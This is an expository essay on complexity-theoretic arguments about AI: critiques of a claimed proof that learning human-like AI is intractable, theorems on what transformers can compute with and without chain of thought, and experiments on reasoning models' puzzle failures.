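The method M in step 1 is supposed to work on human behaviour, but in step 2 it receives data from Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that van Rooij and colleagues themselves describe as having "no special connection to human cognition". *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies this mismatch as the central flaw.

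Guerzhoy points out that the paper uses the letter D for two different things. If D may be any distribution, the proof can work, but it is then about learning arbitrary functions from examples, and theorists have known since Valiant's work in 1984 that some functions can't be learned. If D is the distribution of human behaviour, the problem matches its name, but the proof doesn't show that it is hard. A method that can learn to behave like a person may fail on the data from Perfect-vs-Chance, and then there is no contradiction. According to Guerzhoy, the paper's appendix requires a method that learns "regardless of the distribution", which is much more than the main text describes.

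Reducing an artificial problem to a natural one is generally legitimate. The reduction from satisfiability to Clique produces friendship networks that no real people ever formed, but it is still valid because Clique is defined for all networks. It doesn't show that finding groups of friends on Facebook is hard. Similarly, van Rooij and colleagues proved that a general learning problem is hard, which doesn't establish their conclusion about the specific case of learning human-like AI.

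Guerzhoy makes the same point with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If "recognising the pictures in ImageNet" replaces "human-like AI" throughout the proof, the mathematics is unchanged, yet programs have learned to recognise those pictures. Defenders could answer that ImageNet is a fixed task, whereas the theorem is about situations of growing complexity. That answer does not apply to the mushroom checklists described earlier, which the crossing-out method provably learns in polynomial time for any number of features. If "edible mushrooms" replaced "human behaviour", the same six steps would falsely conclude that no fast method can learn these checklists.

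### The structure of human behaviour

Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Guerzhoy mentions that natural images have a hierarchical structure and that a person's chess moves obey the rules of chess. Learning methods have inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to prefer some patterns over others, and a bias that suits the data can make learning feasible when a blind search is not. This is thought to be why convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns all over a picture, learn easily from photographs. Nobody knows whether an equally good bias exists for human behaviour as a whole, and no proof rules one out.

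Guerzhoy considers a possible defence of the theorem and sees several difficulties with it. The defence is that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so some human behaviour might be as hard to learn as the data in Perfect-vs-Chance. But if the examples include the intermediate steps on the paper, the learning problem may become easy. It may also be easy if the algorithms people follow resemble computer programs in the training data. If the examples leave out something essential, such as the secret key a person uses to encrypt messages, learning is impossible. A machine that failed for this reason would be no less human-like, though, because another person couldn't imitate the encrypted messages without the key either.

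The low bar strengthens the theorem only when D is arbitrary. When D means human behaviour, a trivial program can meet it. Suppose that in one situation out of a thousand, somebody asks for the sum of two numbers. A program that answers those questions correctly and behaves at random the rest of the time is human-like slightly more often than chance. Unless such questions become vanishingly rare as situations get longer, the program meets the formal standard for AI-by-Learning, even though it can only add. Under this reading, the problem is easy, and the claim that no existing system reaches the standard is false.

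### Infants and evolution

If human thought is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, then an infant's brain runs a learning method. The infant observes how people behave in various situations, and some years later behaves like a person. Ingenia can use any possible method, including a simulation of that one. If the theorem covered human behaviour, it would seem to imply that children can't grow up to be human-like. The comparison isn't exact, because children also ask questions and try things out, while Ingenia only collects examples. But Ingenia only has to do slightly better than chance, and children do much better than that.

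When a theory of analogy turns out to be NP-hard, theorists following the tractable cognition thesis restrict its inputs, because people evidently do make analogies. Children evidently learn to behave like people, so the same reasoning suggests that a formal account of that learning should restrict the distributions it covers. The proof no longer applies once the distributions are restricted.

Infants do start with brains that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. The theorem doesn't show that this evolution was infeasible, because evolution didn't have to reproduce a given set of behaviours. Natural selection kept whatever survived, whether or not it led to human minds.

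In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) examined three proposals for how the mind avoids intractable problems. One, the "adaptive toolbox", is that people use a collection of simple rules, each suited to certain circumstances. All three proposals attribute the mind's shortcuts to evolution. Rich and colleagues argue that this only moves the difficulty, since evolution would have to produce the right shortcuts.

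A fast method for learning human behaviour may exist, as infants' learning suggests, but still be infeasible for engineers to find. This possibility is close to Kalai's variant of the inefficiency claim. It would be a serious obstacle to human-like AI, but the Ingenia Theorem can't establish it, because the theorem assumes that Ingenia already has access to every method.

### How long may the program be?

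A less noticed weakness concerns the limit K. In Hirahara's hard cases, when a perfect program exists, it labels each string by whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. Hirahara remarks that a rule that fits is easy to find with Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations. The hard part is deciding whether a small program can express such a rule.

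For strings of 1,000 bits, a program can list the relevant positions in 1,000 bits, plus a few more for the instructions. By the bound on examples given earlier, any rule of this kind that fits about 70,000 examples would be accurate to within 1%. An engineer who could use a program of that length, about two lines of print, would therefore have no difficulty with these cases, which are hard only if K is smaller. Practical engineers rarely need the shortest possible program, and a network with billions of weights has more than enough room for one this long.

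Theorists have tried to prove learning NP-hard without such a limit. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) cites a 2008 result by Applebaum, Barak and Xiao that certain standard kinds of reduction cannot prove this unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most theorists consider very unlikely. In *Witness Encryption and NP-hardness of Learning* (2025), Goldberg and Kabanets removed the limit for a type of program that can access any place in its memory directly, but the question is still open for ordinary logic circuits. They take their results as evidence that learning is probably NP-hard for circuits too.

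This gap matters less than the one Guerzhoy found. If one-way functions exist, some rules can't be learned in polynomial time, however long the learner's program is. Van Rooij and colleagues could therefore drop the limit on length by making this stronger assumption. But their theorem would still be about arbitrary distributions.

### The authors' position since 2024

Van Rooij and colleagues, whose paper appeared before Guerzhoy's, answer sceptics by arguing that the apparent successes of existing systems disappear under rigorous testing, as one would expect from the theorem. However, if the proof fails for human behaviour, errors in current systems can't establish its conclusion, because systems would also make errors if human-like AI were feasible but engineers had not yet finished building it.

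The Dutch site Neerlandistiek (2024) had already given a milder version of the theorem in its report on a presentation by van Rooij. In this version, learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". That allows for the assumptions that inductive biases supply, but it still assumes that human cognition is as hard to learn as an arbitrary function.

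Van Rooij and Guest have since repeated the practical warning in an article for psychologists, which treats the earlier result as established. They call it very risky to let AI systems replace human thinking in research, according to Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*. One can accept much of that advice without accepting the theorem, because a system that imitates people's answers may reach them quite differently, and a psychologist who studies it may learn little about people.

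### What a sound proof would need

A precise description of human behaviour, which Guerzhoy lists as the first requirement for proving the informal claim, would not be enough to prove it. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some program A behaves as people do. If so, there is also a fast "learning method" that ignores the examples and prints A. Nobody knows how to write that method, but a proof that no fast method exists must rule out unknown methods too.

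A proof would therefore have to concern a family of distributions, from which the learner must identify the right one using examples. The family might consist of the ways people could behave if they had grown up with other languages, customs and personalities. The reduction would have to turn every instance of some hard problem into a member of this family, rather than into strings labelled by counting 1s. Even that would be a worst-case result. Real people might be among the easy members, so the proof would have to show that typical members are hard, which usually requires assumptions like those in cryptography.

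Guerzhoy adds that if only part of human behaviour is unlearnable, someone must argue that this part is interesting in itself. He thinks attempting such a reduction is conceptually possible, but he doesn't claim that one exists. He also stresses that he hasn't proved that human-level AI is learnable.

Infants would remain the hardest case for a proof that human-like AI cannot be learned in feasible time. They learn the language and customs of whoever raises them from a few years of experience, with a brain that runs on about 20 watts. Such a proof would have to identify something that infants start with and that engineers can neither copy nor find for themselves.

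## Limits proved for language models and what tests show, 2020 to 2026

Van Rooij and colleagues wanted a theorem about every possible way of learning from data. Other theorists have studied a single design, the transformer, the neural network behind current language models. They ask what a transformer could compute if training had found the best possible weights. Their theorems are sound, but some readers have turned them into claims about AI in general.

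### A fixed amount of work per token

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a fixed number of layers, such as 32 or 80. In each layer, an operation called attention gives each position information from earlier positions, and a small network then processes each position separately. All positions go through a layer at the same time. After the last layer, the model picks one new token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

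The amount of work in a pass depends on the length of the text but not on the difficulty of the question. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, found that a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, always performs 109,243,372,873 arithmetic operations on an input of 17 tokens. It does so when someone asks it to explain renewable energy, and also when someone asks for a number whose square is four times its double minus twelve. (Both 2 and 6 work.)

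For the theorems, the number of layers matters more than the number of operations, because operations within a layer can mostly run in parallel, while the layers must run one after another. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the model reads a list of 1,000 swaps, such as "swap cups 2 and 5". The obvious method is to follow the ball one swap at a time, which takes 1,000 steps in a row. A model with 80 layers that has to name the final cup immediately has too few layers to do this.

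### What a single pass can compute

Early papers reached opposite conclusions about how powerful transformers are because they started from different assumptions. In 2019 Pérez and colleagues showed that a transformer whose numbers have unlimited precision could simulate any computer. Hahn in 2020, and Hao and colleagues in 2022, showed that transformers with a restricted form of attention can't always tell which of two symbols is more common in a long text.

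In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) studied transformers that compute with numbers of on the order of log n bits when the text has n tokens. That is enough bits to number every position in the text. For example, a million positions need 20 bits. They proved that in a single pass such a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰.

TC⁰ contains the yes-or-no problems that can be solved by circuits of "and", "or", "not" and majority gates with fixed depth. A majority gate outputs "yes" if more than half of its inputs are "yes". The number of gates may grow polynomially with the input size, but the depth, which is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output, must stay within the same limit for all input sizes. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain why transformers fit this description. A few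 levels of gates can compute everything in one layer, including the averaging of n numbers that attention requires. Since the number of layers is fixed, the circuit for the whole transformer also has fixed depth.

Shallow circuits of this kind, which define the class TC⁰, can count votes, sort a list and multiply two long numbers, but they probably can't follow the ball. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking a ball under five cups is as hard as any problem in the class NC¹, which most theorists believe is larger than TC⁰. With four cups, shallow circuits are enough. For the same algebraic reason, there is a general formula for solving fourth-degree equations but not fifth-degree ones.

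Merrill and Sabharwal list other tasks that are probably too hard for one pass, such as solving simultaneous linear equations, planning and satisfiability. These limits depend on conjectures, because nobody has even proved that TC⁰ differs from NP.

The permanent is also on their list, and the proof that transformers can't compute it needs no conjecture. The permanent of a square grid of numbers is calculated like the determinant, but with every minus sign in the formula changed to a plus, so for a 2 × 2 grid it is ad + bc. In 1999 Eric Allender proved that TC⁰ circuits can't compute the permanent if a sufficiently simple rule generates the circuits for all sizes. David Chiang's *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) shows that such circuits can compute whatever transformers can. The permanent is also the subject of the algebraic conjecture that OpenAI and Anthropic claimed to prove in November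 2026, though a proof wouldn't settle P versus NP, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* points out.

The 2022 theorem doesn't rule out success on short inputs, and it mostly concerns exact answers. It also assumes the model doesn't read its own earlier output, but every chatbot does.

Transformers process all positions in parallel, so companies can train them on thousands of chips at once. Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any equally parallel design will have similar limits, and named this the parallelism tradeoff. If they are right, the limits apply to a family of designs that engineers chose for speed. A machine that works through the text one step at a time could follow the ball easily.

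### More layers, more precision, more room

Grouping the swaps reduces the number of sequential steps in the cup problem. In the first round, different positions in the text can each combine two neighbouring swaps into one rearrangement of the five cups. The next round combines those rearrangements in pairs, and so on until one remains. A thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. For n swaps, the number of rounds grows only as log n, but a long enough list still needs more rounds than the model has layers.

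Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a transformer that repeats a block of its layers about log n times can solve such problems and can also find out whether a network contains a route from one point to another. They calculated that an ordinary model with 32 layers and suitable weights can solve the route problem for networks of up to 128 points. Every two further layers double that number, so the 80 layers of a larger Llama model are enough for 2.1 billion points. The limit on fixed depth still applies to that model, but only for networks far too large to describe in a prompt.

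The proofs do not establish whether training finds suitable weights. In experiments on problems like the cups example, the depth transformers needed to learn the task grew with log n, much as the theory predicts.

More precise numbers help much less than more layers. If the precision stays fixed as the text gets longer, a single pass can't always tell which of two candidates received more votes. A precision of about log n bits, where n is the length of the text, makes this comparison possible. Chiang found that a single pass remains inside TC⁰ even at precisions far beyond anything practical.

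Another approach is to add blank tokens after the question, giving the model more positions to calculate in. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that with polynomially many blanks, a transformer of fixed depth can solve every problem in TC⁰ and no others. The model processes the extra positions in parallel, so they don't help with calculations that need a long chain of steps. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) found that the type of attention and the width of the network hardly affect this result, but that with fixed precision the model can no longer simulate the majority gates that TC⁰ circuits use.

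A model with both blanks and repeated layers can solve more problems. If the number of repetitions may grow like any fixed power of log n, the model can solve every problem in NC. These are the problems that a parallel computer with polynomially many processors can solve in a number of steps that also grows like a power of log n. Nobody knows whether NC includes every problem in P.

### What written steps add

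A model can also write down intermediate results before it answers, a method called chain of thought. For the cups, it can write the ball's position after every swap. Each new position depends only on the previous one and the next swap, so the model can work it out in a single pass, and it needs one short note per swap, even for a thousand swaps. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes the written tokens as the memory that carries a calculation from one pass to the next. It adds that people shouldn't read the tokens as a faithful explanation of how the model reached its answer.

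Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that with polynomially many written steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. Their proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape and moves left or right after each step. The model writes one token per step, recording the symbol that the machine wrote and the direction in which it moved. To find out which symbol the machine reads next, the model does the following:

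1. Add up all the moves so far, which gives the machine's current place on the tape.
2. Look back for the last step at which the machine was in that place.
3. Read the symbol that it wrote there.

A fixed number of layers can do this, so each step of the machine takes one token. The model never stores the tape, because the record of past steps contains everything that was ever on it.

The power of a transformer therefore depends on how many steps it may write. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the main results, here for numbers with about log n bits:

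| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | The cup problem and similar ones, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Everything that any computer can solve |

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) showed that a transformer can imitate a circuit by writing out intermediate steps, roughly one token per gate, even when its numbers have a fixed precision.

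These constructions use slightly idealised attention, and a polynomial number of steps can be very large. An algorithm that takes n² steps on a text of 10,000 tokens would require the model to write 100 million tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal expected that running a large model that many times would usually be impractical. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses repeating a model's layers without writing tokens, which can do at least as much as a deterministic chain of thought with the same number of rounds.

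Some tasks may need many written steps. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) proved that counting votes, or finding a route in a network, takes a number of tokens proportional to the length of the input. The proof assumes that only a fixed amount of information can flow from the earlier part of the text to the later part. But under the 2022 assumptions, a transformer can count votes in one pass. The theorem therefore applies to real models only to the extent that their attention is this narrow, which experiments would have to determine.

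Writing out steps removes the weakness shown by the 2022 theorem without changing the network's design, but it doesn't make NP-complete problems easier for a language model than for other computers.

### The argument that AI agents must fail

Sikka and Sikka argue that language models, and the agents built from them, are bound to fail at many tasks because the models do a fixed amount of work per token. They estimate that a model performs about N² × d operations on a prompt of N tokens, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. They claim that if the prompt contains a task whose difficulty grows like n³ or faster, for some n smaller than N, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate". They rely on a 1965 theorem by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, which implies that some problems solvable in n³ steps can't be solved in n² steps.

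A language model that must answer with a single token can't reliably answer questions that take more operations than it performs in one pass.

But the examples don't support the broader claim. In one, the model has to list every string of k tokens from a set of n tokens. With two tokens and k = 100, there are 2¹⁰⁰ strings, which no computer could print. Sikka and Sikka say that a model can't count the strings either, but the number of strings is n to the power k, which is 1,048,576 for two tokens and k = 20.

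Another example is multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes about n³ steps by the usual method. The prompt has to contain both matrices, so N is at least 2n² and N² is at least 4n⁴. The model therefore performs more than n³ operations for every token of its answer, by the paper's own formula. Fewer than n³ steps can also suffice, since Volker Strassen found a faster method in 1969. In November 2026 OpenAI claimed to have proved that the best possible exponent is 2.25, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*. The 1965 theorem guarantees that hard problems exist but doesn't show that any particular task is one of them.

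They also consider an agent that checks whether a tour of 20 cities is the shortest. Without shortcuts, the agent has to compare the tour with about 6 × 10¹⁶ others. As with Cherniak's truth table, this rules out only the slowest method, and the researchers who solved the tour of 85,900 places used a faster one.

Transformers, like ordinary processors, do a limited amount of work per step but can run long programs by taking many steps, as the theorem of 2023 shows. Sikka and Sikka doubt that longer reasoning helps, because each step still has the same limited complexity, but that limit doesn't prevent many steps together from computing more than one step can.

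Their other, better reason is that the number of reasoning tokens is far too small for many complex tasks. With 64,000 tokens, a model can imitate 64,000 steps of a Turing machine. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would finish them in 64 millionths of a second.

For that reason, it makes sense to have the model write a program and an ordinary computer run it. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two Qwen3 models on a symbolic task that gets deeper with every step. Running code kept their accuracy from collapsing at the 31st step. The researchers then switched code execution off for the 32nd step, leaving the models the record of their earlier work. The models chose the right next step in at most 0.4% of trials, no better than picking at random from 220 options.

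Even with a tool, a language model can be much slower than ordinary code. In *Doing Less with More*, Sheth (2026) gave several language models 1,000 arithmetic expressions. On their own, the models got at most 92.9% right. The best agent with a calculating tool got 99.9% right, but it took nearly a million times as long as a few lines of ordinary code, which got them all right.

Vishal Sikka himself accepts that tools help. Futurism's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds* quotes him as saying that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations", but its headline leaves out this qualification. The Financial Express column *The ceiling problem* describes a limit that engineering can raise but never remove. An agent with a computer does have such a limit, but it is the same one every computer has. The column's stronger point is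 that a model may not use a calculator when it needs one. The theorems don't address that problem, which can make an agent unreliable even at easy tasks.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Sikka and Sikka cited an experiment by Apple researchers as evidence that longer reasoning fails. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Companies train these models to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers used puzzles because they could make them harder one piece at a time and check every move with a program.

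In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a pile of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks temporarily. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The other puzzles were swapping two rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and taking pairs of people across a river in a small boat while following rules about who may be left together. For each puzzle size, the researchers analysed 25 attempts per model, and they let Claude and DeepSeek write up to 64,000 tokens.

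On the easiest puzzles, models without a long chain of thought did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but on larger ones both kinds fell to zero accuracy. In the Tower of Hanoi this happened at around eight disks. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the correct algorithm didn't help.

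Critics objected that the models had hit their token limits before they could finish writing the answer. The table can be used to check this objection, assuming ten tokens per move. It also shows how often a model would complete the whole solution if it made each move correctly with a fixed probability.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the answer | Flawless at 99% per move | Flawless at 99.9% per move |
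|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | almost never | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | almost never | almost never |

The objection is correct for 13 disks or more, and the revised version of the Apple paper omits those cases. But an answer for eight disks uses only a small fraction of the token limit, so the limit doesn't explain the failures at that size.

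A small, constant error rate could explain much of the collapse. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, its chance of solving the puzzle drops from 73% with five disks to 8% with eight, although it is no worse at any single move. Cutting the error rate to a tenth delays the drop by only about three disks. However, a constant error rate doesn't explain why the models wrote less on the harder puzzles.

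*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a test that asked several models for a short program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, instead of asking for the moves themselves. The models wrote the program with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. The test was preliminary, and the program appears in many textbooks, so the models may have remembered it. Still, the test shows that they could state a method that they couldn't carry out move by move.

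The river puzzle had a more basic flaw. The larger puzzles used a boat for three people, which makes them unsolvable with six or more pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated both experiments. On solvable versions of the river puzzle, the models managed more than 100 pairs. In the Tower of Hanoi, they still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they could work through the puzzle in stages. The retest therefore confirmed the Apple group's result for the Tower of Hanoi, but the group's conclusion about a general collapse doesn't hold for the river puzzle. These results concern models from early 2025, and newer ones may fail at a different size.

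### Whether errors follow hardness or length

In complexity theory, the Tower of Hanoi is an easy puzzle, although its solution is long. The number of zeros at the end of a move's number in binary determines which disk moves. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, which ends in two zeros, so the third-smallest disk moves. A similar rule determines the pegs. A shallow circuit can apply these rules, so a transformer with suitable weights could produce any given move in a single pass. The collapse at eight disks therefore doesn't follow from the theorems about TC⁰.

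*To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) also suggests that the length of the answer matters. Its researchers trained state-space models, which keep a memory of fixed size instead of looking back over the whole text, to solve puzzles using an external memory. The models solved somewhat larger Towers of Hanoi than those they had trained on, but the improvement was smaller than on other tasks. The researchers note that this is the only task in which the answer grows exponentially.

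Length isn't the only cause of errors, though. In the original Apple experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, yet it failed at the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11. The Apple group suggested that the model had seen few examples of such puzzles in training. An answer's length also doesn't measure how hard the answer is to find. The *Comment* points out that the Tower of Hanoi has only one sensible move at each point, while finding the shortest way to rearrange stacks of blocks is NP-hard, even though the solution is short.

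Newer tests use puzzles that require more search. *TopoBench* (2026) gave DeepSeek V3.2 900 puzzles about connections and shapes, 50 for each combination of puzzle type and difficulty. The model solved 308 of them, or 34%. In 464 cases it said it was giving up, after writing 42,425 tokens on average, about twice as many as in its correct solutions. It never gave up before 22,000 tokens. In the Apple experiment, by contrast, the models wrote less as they approached failure. The TopoBench result looks more like a search that reached a length limit. The researchers warn that harder puzzles make the model both write longer attempts and give up more often, so the figures don't show that length caused it to give up.

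*Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) tested eight models on spatial puzzles at five levels of difficulty. The models wrote more than five times as many tokens when they had to make one move at a time instead of giving the whole solution at once. Letting them undo moves roughly doubled the number again. The models that wrote more did not reliably solve more puzzles. The theorems about written steps guarantee only that good weights exist, and these results suggest that training hadn't found weights that used all the extra steps.

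Simple arithmetic and the Tower of Hanoi are easy for any ordinary program, so a model's errors on them show that it is unreliable over many steps, not that it has reached a limit of complexity theory. For the puzzles that require search, hardness and length increase together, and the published figures don't separate their effects.

Satisfiability formulas could test whether a language model's errors depend on a problem's length or its hardness. A random formula with 430 clauses of three literals each is about as hard as a formula of its size can be if it has 100 variables, but easy if it has 200. The two formulas are the same length. If a model's errors depend on length, it should do about equally well on both, but if they depend on hardness, it should do much worse on the one with 100 variables.
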